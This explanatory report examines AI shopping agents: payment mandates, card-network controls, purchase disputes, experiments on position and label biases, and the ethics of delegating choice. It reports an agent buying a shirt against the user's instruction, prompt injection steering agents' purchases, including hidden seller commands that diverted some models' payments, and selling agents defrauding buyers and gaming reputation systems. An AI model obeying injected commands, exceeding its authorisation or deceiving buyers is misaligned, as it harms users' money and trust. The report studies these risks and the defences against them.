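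Developers can add new conditions, such as a maximum price per wash. But a shop or payment company that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, so the household could set a price limit per wash only where the shop and payment company supported it. AP2 has no standard condition for a pod count or a cancellation window, so the agent's supplier would have to provide both.

A Payment Mandate can allow monthly purchases, up to a maximum number and a total budget. To prevent duplicate purchases, the specification bars an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. This rule makes sense for a one-time purchase such as concert tickets, but the documentation doesn't fully explain how it applies to repeat orders such as monthly detergent.

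AP2 recommends that mandates expire after the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. The mandates in its examples last one hour. A mandate to buy detergent would have to last much longer, which gives the household's circumstances more time to change. The documentation recommends but doesn't require notifying users even about autonomous purchases and giving them a way to manage active mandates.

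#### Limiting the damage from a bad choice

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a source such as a product page manipulates an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on conventional code to enforce the user's conditions.

This limits the damage but doesn't improve the agent's choices. An attacker who manipulated the detergent agent could still make it buy the worst pack on the approved list at the highest permitted price, but couldn't make it spend more than its $120 budget. A household that sets its limits far above what it expects to pay, in case prices rise, gives up some of this protection.

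Another weakness is that the shop itself checks whether the products meet the user's conditions, while payment companies check the amount and the seller. The shop earns money if the order goes through, so it has little reason to look for problems. But in a dispute, someone else can use the signed mandates to repeat the check.

Separating the mandates can also protect the user's bargaining position. The price limit is in the Payment Mandate, which the agent doesn't send directly to the shop. A shop that knew the household would pay $15 might stop offering the detergent for $12. This protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments.

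### Spending controls from Visa and Mastercard

Visa plans to let users set their own spending limits, merchant lists and approval steps. When Visa and OpenAI announced their agreement in June 2026, they didn't yet know how this would work for users, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*. ChatGPT Wallet, which followed in November, requires approval for every purchase.

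Mastercard has focused more on identifying agents and recording what users authorised. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that only registered agents can pay through Mastercard's Agent Pay system. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a standard for tracing an agent's actions back to the user's permission. Visa similarly has a directory and a protocol that help merchants distinguish verified agents from other bots.

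*AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration video in which the owner of a snack business gives an agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. The agent can spend the money on images, music, a script and advertising space. Roberts also expects agents to make payments as small as 27 cents, which would be tedious to approve individually. A total budget suits this kind of task, although it doesn't show whether each purchase was worthwhile.

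Spending caps and agent registration prevent different problems. A $15 cap can stop a registered agent from buying a $40 pack of detergent, and registration can stop an unknown bot from buying a $12 pack. Neither would stop a registered agent from buying the wrong $12 pack. In a related criticism, Birch argues that registration with a card network doesn't by itself provide portable proof of whom an agent represents and what that person has authorised.

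The two companies' systems may become more alike, because members from both chair the FIDO Alliance group developing payment standards from AP2 and Verifiable Intent.

### Products that allow unattended purchases

In late 2026, consumers can already leave some purchases entirely to software, but the best-known general-purpose agents still ask before paying.

| Product | Can it buy without approval each time? | Main control |
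|---|---|---|
| Amazon Subscribe & Save | Yes | The customer can skip or cancel before a cut-off date |
| Amazon Dash Replenishment | Yes, if the customer signs up for automatic orders | The customer can correct the stock count |
| Alexa for Shopping's automatic buying | Yes, when the price drops far enough | The customer picks the item and the target price |
| PayBox | Yes | The user can limit purchases or require notice |
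| Meta's Muse | No | The user approves each total |
| ChatGPT Wallet | No | The user approves each purchase |

PayBox gives an agent the most freedom of these products. The payments company MoonPay announced it in July 2026 as a wallet that Claude and ChatGPT users can fill with money for their agents to spend. It works with any merchant that can deal with agents. Roberts (2026), in *MoonPay to launch universal AI shopping wallet*, reports that users can restrict it to purchases under $100 or require notice before each one. The agent also can't spend more than the wallet's balance. Robinhood and Coinbase also offer tools for giving agents money to shop with.

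Users of Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can limit its permissions to a task, service, transaction or period, and it can then carry out authorised lower-risk tasks without asking each time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). But it can't make purchases this way. Stripe, whose Link wallet handles many of Muse's payments, states that users approve the total every time. At shops that don't accept Link, the wallet issues a single-use card for the approved purchase.

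PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta's designers limited approval to actions that are hard to undo because they were concerned about approval fatigue. Keeping approval for purchases seems sensible because they often cost much more than a routine item like detergent. Birch cites Meta's report that Muse purchases averaged over $200.

Amazon's services carry less risk because the software usually decides only when to order, while an agent using PayBox can also choose the product and the shop.

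Visa and Mastercard have also announced live agent payments in Europe, including what Birch describes as Denmark's first payment made entirely by an AI agent. These announcements show that the payment systems work, but not how often customers let agents buy unattended.

### The shirt that the user didn't want to buy

An agent can also buy something without permission. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. When the user disputes the charge, three companies check their records.

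| Company | What its record shows | What its record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | The order came through the user's account | Whether the user wanted the agent to buy anything |
| AI provider | The user told the agent not to buy | What permission the retailer relied on |
| Payment service | The user's account paid for the shirt | Which task the payment belonged to |

All three records can be accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the instruction.

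An unwanted purchase may result from permission the user gave weeks earlier, when connecting the agent to the shop. Many websites handle such connections with OAuth, a standard that gives an application an access token instead of the user's password. The token may permit checkout even if the user has told the agent only to search today. The retailer completes the order because the token is valid and the AI provider's system doesn't tell it that the agent was not allowed to buy.

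#### Linking the records

Luitel proposes making the user's limits travel with the task:

1. The AI provider keeps the original request and turns it into limits that other companies can check. For the shirt, the agent may search for 15 minutes, but it can't buy anything or give another agent the power to buy.
2. The user checks and approves these limits before the agent starts.
3. The provider signs an authorisation record that links the user's account, the agent, the task and the limits.
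4. A random task reference accompanies each request, and every company involved saves it.
5. The retailer checks the signed record at checkout and refuses the order, because the limits don't allow a purchase.
6. Each company keeps a record that reveals any later changes. The user gets a plain-language receipt explaining that the agent tried to check out and the retailer blocked it.

The task reference connects the records but doesn't give anyone permission to buy. It contains no name or account number, though even a random reference could help companies track someone across services. Luitel therefore recommends that it expire quickly and be visible only to the companies involved.

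AP2 already provides part of this system. A shop that follows AP2 must receive a valid Checkout Mandate before completing an order. The user in the shirt case never approved one, so the shop should refuse the order. But AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep their records, how an investigator can retrieve them, or who bears the loss.

The larger obstacle is that an agent may not use AP2 at all. PPC Land describes an inspection of Muse's code that found a mode for typing card details into a shop's ordinary checkout form. A shop that receives an order this way may not receive an AP2 mandate to check. AP2 works alongside shopping standards such as Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, but a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 with the relevant files.

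Public standards may also take a while to reach consumers. The US standards agency, NIST, plans to start with agents that operate inside organisations, where the systems they use are easier to control and monitor. Luitel notes that NIST has left consumer agents that move between companies for later.

Linked records would settle the shirt dispute because the user gave a clear instruction not to buy. They would be less help to the household that received 12 detergent pods for $14.40, because every record would correctly show that the household had authorised the purchase.

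## What purchasing agents choose when nobody checks

A household can allow an agent to buy fragrance-free detergent for up to $15, but the agent still decides which of the permitted packs to order. If nobody checks the order, no person compares that pack with the others. Sellers then compete to be chosen by a language model instead of a shopper, and the household pays for the model's choice even when it is a mistake.

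A platform can influence the choice by changing what the agent sees, such as product order and labels. It can also supply the agent, which MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* compares to rented bowling shoes because customers use it without owning it. Even an agent that customers bring themselves has to read the platform's pages. Most experiments so far have kept the model the same and changed the page.

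### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested AI models as shopping agents in a mock online shop. The agent searched for one of eight types of product, from toilet paper to washing machines, took a screenshot of the results and chose one item. Each page showed eight products from Amazon in two rows of four, with their prices, star ratings and numbers of reviews. The agent's instructions asked for something that would suit a typical person and gave no other preferences.

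The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers considered too slow for shopping. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so the results mainly show how early shopping agents behaved.

#### Tasks with one right answer

On some pages, the eight products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent choosing at random would miss the best product 87.5% of the time. The table shows how often each model missed it.

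| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 21.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

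Newer models made far fewer mistakes about price. They improved less steadily on ratings, where Claude Sonnet 4 did worse than the version before it.

Some agents noticed that one product was cheaper but rejected it because, they said, the low price might be a display error or another price was more standard. Missing a 1% discount on a $12 bottle of detergent wastes only 12 cents, but the same reasoning could make an agent pass up a real bargain. A spending limit wouldn't prevent this if both prices were below it.

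The agents were better at following explicit instructions. When the user gave a budget, a colour or a brand that only one product matched, the newest models almost always chose that product. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception, choosing the wrong colour 3.8% of the time.

#### Position and labels

To measure what else affected the agents' choices, Allouah and colleagues generated 500 versions of the page for each category. They shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random, so the labels were unrelated to the products' quality.

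The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, in which each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection:

new odds = old odds × e^(effect of the feature)

Suppose Gemini 2.5 Flash has a 10% chance of choosing a certain lamp, which is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The estimated effect of an "Overall Pick" label is 1.897, which multiplies the odds by e^1.897, or about 6.7. This raises the odds to 0.74, a 43% chance. The next table applies the same calculation to other changes, always starting from a 10% chance.

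| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gains 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |

By this report's measure, the "Overall Pick" label had an influence of 10 to 33 percentage points. Allouah and colleagues also calculated that, with Claude Sonnet 4, a seller could charge 92% more for a product with the label without losing sales. An agent using that model would be about as likely to buy a $23 bottle of detergent with the label as the same bottle for $12 without it. This may be reasonable if the platform gives the label only to excellent products, but the agent has no way to check.

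All three models favoured the top row, but different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to one of the middle places in the top row raised the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 would select it from 4.5% to about 22%. People also respond to position. Because the models favour different columns, a shop can't design one order that is ideal for all of them.

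The models were slightly less likely to choose a product labeled "Sponsored", but sellers usually pay for sponsorship to get a better position, and position affected the choice more than the label did. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that had a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row would have about a 25% chance in the sponsored spot directly above.

#### What instructions could change

Telling the agents to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced the effect for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Position also mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the effect didn't come only from how they read screenshots.

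An instruction to prioritise price worked much better. With it, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of selection by 81% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 165% with GPT-4.1. The "Overall Pick" label lost nearly all its effect, though position still had some influence. A household can therefore control how its agent weighs price by writing a better standing instruction, but it can't rely on an instruction to remove a bias that the agent's output is unlikely to reveal.

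#### When sellers rewrote their listings

Sellers can also adapt to the agents. In each category, the researchers randomly picked one product that agents sometimes bought and asked GPT-4.1 to improve its title. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. The agents then shopped from the page 200 more times.

Rewriting a product's title raised its market share by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but about a quarter produced large gains. For example, a leather desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 when its new title described it as large, non-slip and waterproof nearer the start. The same title raised the pad's share by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

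A clearer title can help a buyer, so these gains don't prove that the agents chose badly. But the desk pad and its price hadn't changed. The experiment also let only one seller rewrite a title, and only once. If every seller did the same, some of the gains might cancel out.

#### Newer models in the same shop

The team later repeated the work with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. A poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reports the same general pattern. Position effects differed between models, "Sponsored" labels reduced sales, platform endorsements increased them significantly, and rewritten descriptions could raise a seller's market share. Simple mistakes about price, however, had already become rare.

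### Agents and people choosing between the same products

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 AI models with people. Each agent had two similar products open in separate browser tabs and had to put the better one in its cart. The researchers used 50 pairs of products and added short sales phrases to some of the products, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made it a top pick. Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs.

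The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of selection, in percentage points. A negative number means the feature made selection less likely.

| Who chose | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Sales phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 |
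| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap model, almost always bought whichever of the two products appeared first. Most of the other models relied heavily on ratings, even though the two products' ratings were always close.

The agents seemed to consider the features in order of importance. When the researchers chose pairs with equal ratings, price mattered much more, and Llama 4 Maverick became 93 points more likely to choose the cheaper product. When they made the prices equal too, sales phrases often determined the choice, and the effect of a phrase on GPT-5 rose from 13 points to 53. Sellers of nearly identical products, such as two brands of the same detergent, may therefore have the most to gain from writing for agents.

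#### What the comparison can show

Because the people and the agents saw the same pairs and phrases, the experiment is good evidence that many agents responded more strongly than this group of people did. It is much weaker evidence of how large the difference is. With only 30 people, the only statistically significant human result was the effect of sales phrases. The people also saw only the original pairs, so there is no human result to compare with the agents' responses of more than 90 points, which came from the matched pairs.

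An agent that responds more strongly than a human shopper to ratings or prices doesn't always choose worse. Choosing the higher-rated product is a sensible rule for an agent that knows nothing about its user, and a shopper who ignores a lower price may be careless. However, Cherep and colleagues note that customer ratings are often a poor guide to more objective measures of quality.

Averages also make a group of people look steadier than a single model. Suppose 45 of 100 shoppers firmly prefer one detergent, 45 firmly prefer another, and ten have no preference and always follow a "best seller" label. Moving the label from one detergent to the other shifts the group's choices by only ten percentage points, although it decides what those ten people buy. An agent with no information about its user resembles the ten undecided shoppers. If it rates the two detergents almost equally, a label can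 change its choice nearly every time.

Telling the agents about the user made a large difference. When they were told that the user distrusted expert recommendations, phrases citing experts lost almost all their effect. But a single stated preference tended to dominate the decision. When the agents were told that the user was on a tight budget, they chose largely on price and gave ratings much less weight. A household that mentions its budget in a standing instruction might also need to set a minimum rating.

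### What a sales phrase is worth in money

The share of choices a phrase wins can't exceed 100%, so percentages stop being useful when a phrase works almost every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) instead raises the price of the product with the phrase until agents choose that product only half the time. The extra price at that point shows how much the phrase is worth.

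Researchers tested matched pairs of headphones and coffee machines on seven models, with 113,472 choices in total. In six of the tests, agents chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. But the price increase that cancelled out the phrase's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones.

In one test, a product had the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", while its rival had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences mean the same thing, yet the favourable wording was worth one of the largest premiums. By contrast, a claim that 10,000 customers bought a product may be useful information if it is true.

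The reference model for these tests was GPT-4o, which was already old in 2026. Buecheler and colleagues also tested Jev, a newer kind of model that gives the probability of each choice instead of writing text. Most of the phrases had little effect on Jev's choices, but the strongest claims about popularity still influenced them.

If the household's usual detergent costs $12 and its standing instruction allows up to $15, a phrase worth a 21.4% price premium could lead the agent to pay about $14.57 for an equivalent pack. A $13 limit would rule that pack out.

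### Why one model can concentrate demand

In the mock shop, Allouah and colleagues also counted how often agents bought each product when only the positions changed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same Fitbit Inspire fitness watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two models. Some products, including two brands of stapler, got no sales.

People differ in their tastes and mistakes, so their purchases are spread across many products. But purchasing agents that are copies of one model have the same tendencies. If the model rates one detergent at 8.1 out of 10 and another at 8.0, nearly every copy may choose the first, although hardly any household would notice the difference.

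This hypothetical market has 10,000 households and five detergents, each starting with a fifth of sales. Then half the households let an agent choose, while the other half keep buying as before. The original model picks the plain detergent 80% of the time and the citrus one 20%. An update reverses those figures. In the last column, half the agents use the original model and half use a rival that picks citrus 80% of the time and luxury 20%.

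| Detergent | All households choose | Half use one model | Same model after the update | Half use two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Citrus | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Luxury | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Lavender | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitive | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The plain detergent's market share rises from 20% to 50% without any change in what households like. After the update, it loses 60% of its sales without any change in the product. Using two models spreads sales somewhat, but the lavender and sensitive detergents still lose half their customers because neither model ever picks them.

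A real update like the one in this example happened during the research, when Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper both changed, and one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share. The model also went from slightly favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. In the later version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues again find that agents often buy a few products and ignore others entirely, but that these preferences are unstable.

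In the mock shop, doubling a product's number of reviews let its seller charge 17% to 37% more without losing sales. A product that agents buy often will probably collect more reviews, which may lead agents to buy it even more, concentrating sales further.

This doesn't harm buyers if the favourite is the best product for nearly everyone. The risk is greater when needs vary. For example, a household may need the detergent for sensitive skin but never have told its agent. The problem is probably smaller for agents that know their users well than it was in the mock shop, where every agent had the same generic instructions.

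### Markets where agents buy from agents

Unlike a shop's page, a seller's agent can answer questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for an order. Microsoft released the software publicly. In the larger version, 100 customers looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses.

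The researchers measured each customer's gain as follows:

gain = value of a suitable order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the requested items. Suppose someone wants tacos and outdoor seating, and tacos cost $12 on average. A suitable order is worth $24, so a customer who buys it for $10 gains $14. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, fit is 0 and the customer loses the whole $10.

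When the software gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models still did better than a buyer who chose the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and never asked about the seating.

#### The first offer usually won

Across the models, the agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. A restaurant could gain more by replying quickly than by cooking better food or charging less.

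When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning, so this didn't test its full ability. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its customers' results.

The order of the search results, however, hardly affected the leading models. This seems to conflict with the mock-shop results, where GPT-4.1 strongly favoured certain positions. The difference may be that the mock-shop agents had to choose directly from the page, while these agents could first ask businesses for more information. An agent that can gather details has less reason to rely on position, though it may then favour the business that answers first.

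Some sellers also tried to cheat, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or hidden commands to the buyer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A user who picks a cheaper model for a purchasing agent may therefore get less protection against cheating sellers, as well as a less intelligent agent.

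#### Dishonest sellers in newer simulations

Some sellers know much more than their customers about what the customers need. A mechanic, for example, can recommend an expensive repair that the car doesn't need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates such markets with GPT-5.1 on both sides. The buying agents looked mainly at prices and didn't consider which repair a seller would profit from recommending. When they dealt with the same sellers repeatedly, the selling agents got away with widespread fraud. Sales also became more concentrated than in comparable experiments with people.

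In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), selling agents exploited weaknesses in a reputation system without being told to, but enforcing guarantees reduced the deception. An enforceable refund is therefore more useful to a household than a seller's star rating, especially if the household's purchasing agent is poor at spotting lies.

*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) warns that a simulated market may produce precise figures for prices and benefits even if its sellers never behave in the way the researchers meant to study. For example, a market in which nobody commits fraud can't show whether a safeguard against fraud works. Researchers also need to change one thing at a time, which *BazaarBench* (2026) is designed to do. It runs a second-hand market of 100 agents for 30 simulated days on models such as GPT-5.5, saves the result, and continues from the same point with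 a different model controlling 20 of the agents.

### Where agents do better than shoppers

Agents can also protect people from some common sales tricks. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which AI models played the customers, their assistants and six sellers. Sellers preselected an optional extra costing up to $12 for each rental. Customers could remove it only by cancelling online before a deadline mentioned deep in the contract.

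Without an assistant, the simulated customers cancelled in time on 36% of rentals. This rose to 93% when an assistant told them what to do, and to 97% when it could also cancel for them after they approved its plan. Most of the improvement therefore came from advice, with customers still cancelling for themselves. Even with the assistant, the success rate fell to 13% when the seller accepted cancellations only by phone.

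Huang and Xiao then let the sellers adapt. Customers whose assistants could cancel for them saved $13.70 a day when sellers kept their prices and fees unchanged, but only $8.70 once sellers cut fees and raised their basic rates. About $3.70 of that came from avoiding taxis rather than fees, because unassisted customers sometimes failed to finish booking a car and had to take a taxi, while those with assistants almost never did.

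In 30 simulated markets, spending by customers without assistants rose by an average of only $0.38 a day, too little to distinguish from no change. There was therefore no clear sign that they paid for these savings through the higher rates. They did pay more in some other versions of the market, where sellers relied heavily on fees.

The simulated customers were also unusual because they read the rental terms on 82.5% of days, while an earlier study of real shoppers found that at most 1% opened a software licence. Real people may gain more from an assistant that reads the terms for them, or may ignore its advice more often. A field experiment by Lu and colleagues, which Huang and Xiao cite, gives better evidence that software can help. In it, a shopping tool that showed the full price from the start eliminated most of the overcharging caused by fees that appear late in a purchase.

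Delegating the choice can also prevent mistakes that people make when they compare products. After Williams-Sonoma introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing one rose, probably because the older one now looked like better value. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* models how people focus on whatever stands out in such comparisons. In the model, an accurate shortlist leaves some customers worse off, because a cheaper product beside their best option tempts them to give up more quality than the saving is worth. An agent that chooses for them avoids this mistake.

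Even in that model, the customer may not keep the benefit, because an agent that gives full weight to quality makes it easier for the seller of a better product to raise its price. Labels and position also can't sway the agent in the model, although they did sway the agents in the mock shop.

Experiments therefore need to check both what changes an agent's choice and whether that choice suits the user. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* points out that earlier studies of sponsorship bias don't use a model's choice of product to measure how much the user benefits. An agent could ignore every sales phrase and still order the wrong detergent for a child with a skin allergy. Both the researchers and the agent would have to know about the allergy to detect that mistake.

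## Reasons to keep the choice or hand it over

Even if a purchasing agent always bought the best product for its user, some people would prefer to choose for themselves. They may enjoy choosing, learn from it, or believe that people should make their own decisions. Others would gladly hand over as many purchases as they could. In one economic model, buyers who give up some control pay lower prices.

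### The choice paradox

A household that lets an agent pick its detergent has still made a choice, because it decided to delegate. Gal calls this the choice paradox. If autonomy means making one's own choices, a rule against delegating would also reduce the household's autonomy.

Delegating can be an autonomous act, as the paradox shows, but that one decision may not be worth as much as the many it replaces. The paradox is also less reassuring if users can't tell how the software chooses, a problem that Gal links to deep learning in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice*.

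Much depends on where the software gets the user's preferences. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, describes four kinds of tool that Gal distinguishes:

- **Stated preference:** the user specifies what they want, such as fragrance-free pods for under $15.
- **Menu of preferences:** the user picks from options that the algorithm offers.
- **Predicted preference:** the algorithm infers what the user wants from data, often about other people.
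- **Self-restraint:** the algorithm puts the user's long-term interests ahead of their immediate wishes, for example by refusing to order sweets.

Danaher considers stated-preference tools clearly good for autonomy and predicted-preference tools much less so. Self-restraint tools deliberately block some of the user's later choices. Danaher used one to block distracting apps while writing the paper, and counts this as a gain in autonomy because the restriction served Danaher's own goal.

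### What people gain from choosing

Gal gives three kinds of reason for valuing choice. Delegation affects each of them differently.

| Reason | What delegation can preserve or improve | What it may weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Better or cheaper products for less effort | The ability to choose well, if it needs practice |
| Psychology | Relief from too many options and from doubts about the decision | Identity, meaning and a sense of responsibility |
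| Politics | Control over the main decisions in a person's life | The value of making each choice oneself |

Efficiency is the benefit of choice that delegation preserves best, although Gal doesn't think algorithms can choose efficiently in every case. Some choices may have no best option. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that if the values of the options don't determine which choice is rational, help from AI won't determine it either. An agent can compare the prices of two wedding rings, but a couple may value the rings in ways that make neither the better choice.

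Gal also suggests that the ability to choose may weaken without practice, like a muscle, so people who delegate their shopping might make worse decisions elsewhere. This is more a possibility than a finding. Gal also asks whether the law should set a minimum age for using these tools. An adult who stops comparing detergents still gets plenty of practice from other decisions, so the concern is greater for children, or for people who delegate nearly everything.

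#### Forming preferences and learning from mistakes

Gal sees a conflict between efficiently satisfying people's current preferences and preserving their long-term ability to form new ones. Suppose someone has only ever bought mild coffee. An agent that relies on past orders will keep buying it. This satisfies the person's preference so well that they have no reason to question it, and they may never discover that they prefer a dark roast.

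Mistakes can also teach people what they like. A household that buys a scented detergent and dislikes it will remember this the next time it shops. If an agent buys the detergent and handles the return, the lesson may be stored only in the agent's data, and the household could lose it by switching agents.

Doerfler argues in *Affording Choice* that an algorithm could instead broaden people's tastes by deliberately including some unfamiliar products, much as a film service could reserve 2% of its selections for contemporary Scandinavian films. People who choose for themselves often don't explore much, because they face so many options that they fall back on what they know. This is a good answer to the coffee example, since an agent could occasionally order a dark roast. But the person would still have to taste it and decide whether they liked it, so the agent couldn't do all the learning for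 them.

#### When the act of choosing matters

The political reason for valuing choice is that people should control their own lives, whether or not they choose well. Gal suggests that in voting and choosing a partner, making the choice oneself may matter more than getting the best result. For other decisions, Gal asks whether people need to decide every detail of their lives or can set the general direction and leave the rest to others.

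Most people don't care much which detergent they buy. Someone who refuses on principle to buy from a certain company may care more, but a standing instruction can include that refusal. They would still lose the experience of acting on the principle each time, which may matter to some people.

### The case for choosing not to choose

*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) defends people who would rather not decide. People have limited time and attention, and some prefer to spend them on other things. An institution that makes them choose anyway, supposedly for the sake of their freedom, overrides what they want. Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism".

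Whether a person should choose or delegate depends largely on two costs:

total cost = cost of making the decision + expected cost of errors

Suppose a household spends five minutes choosing each of the 12 bottles of detergent it buys a year, and two hours choosing a refrigerator. It values its time at $20 an hour and makes a mistake in 5% of its purchases. An agent takes none of the household's time but makes a mistake in 10%. Neither product can be returned, so each mistake costs the full price.

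| Purchase | Who chooses | Cost of time | Expected cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bottles of detergent at $12 | Household | $20.00 | $7.20 | $27.20 |
| 12 bottles of detergent at $12 | Agent | $0 | $14.40 | **$14.40** |
| One refrigerator at $900 | Household | $40.00 | $45.00 | **$85.00** |
| One refrigerator at $900 | Agent | $0 | $90.00 | $90.00 |

The household is better off delegating the detergent purchase, even though the agent makes twice as many mistakes. It does slightly better by choosing its own refrigerator, unless it dislikes shopping for appliances. Someone who enjoys shopping might count the two hours as a benefit.

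Sunstein recognises that this comparison can leave out the value of learning and of developing one's own preferences. One compromise is what he calls simplified active choosing, which asks people to choose but lets them accept a default if they would rather not. An agent could offer a household three detergents and a "pick one for me" option.

The main danger is that whoever sets the default may exploit people's willingness to accept it. In Doerfler's example, a car dealer includes expensive, unnecessary features unless the customer objects. Sunstein replies that competing dealers can offer better defaults and that customers will reject a default that is bad enough. This reply is more convincing for a $2,000 extra on a car than for a detergent that costs 50 cents too much, which few people would notice. Customers who check can protect themselves. In the model in *Recommendations with Costly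 Verification* (2026), only consumers who accept recommendations blindly end up with the bad products.

### Whether algorithms threaten autonomy

Sunstein assumes that people remain free to take back the choices they hand over. Danaher examines that freedom using three conditions for autonomy adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz. An autonomous person can plan how to reach their goals, has an adequate range of options, and is independent of coercion and manipulation. Danaher treats these conditions as matters of degree, so a tool can improve one while weakening another.

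Danaher sees little threat to people's ability to plan, because digital assistants rely on users having goals. The effect on people's options is mixed. A shortlist may reflect a company's interests, but a person facing ten million films in random order might be unable to choose.

Independence is the greater worry because companies can keep changing a tool after people come to trust it. Danaher describes two ways this could undermine autonomy.

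Hypernudging, a term from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, is nudging by an algorithm that can arrange the options differently for each person and keep adjusting them as it learns. An ordinary nudge, such as a shop putting healthy food at eye level, is the same for everyone and rarely changes. To sell the same detergent to two customers, an algorithm might show one a discount and the other a glowing review.

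Tom O'Shea uses the term "micro-domination" for many small decisions that others can impose on a person, each too minor to contest. He was writing about people with disabilities who depend on others for help with washing, eating and going out. On this view, people can lack freedom even if nobody interferes with them, because somebody could do so at will. An agent's supplier could gain a mild form of this power. If an update added 20 cents to the price of each of a household's 200 yearly purchases, the household would lose $40 a year, but no single purchase would be worth a complaint.

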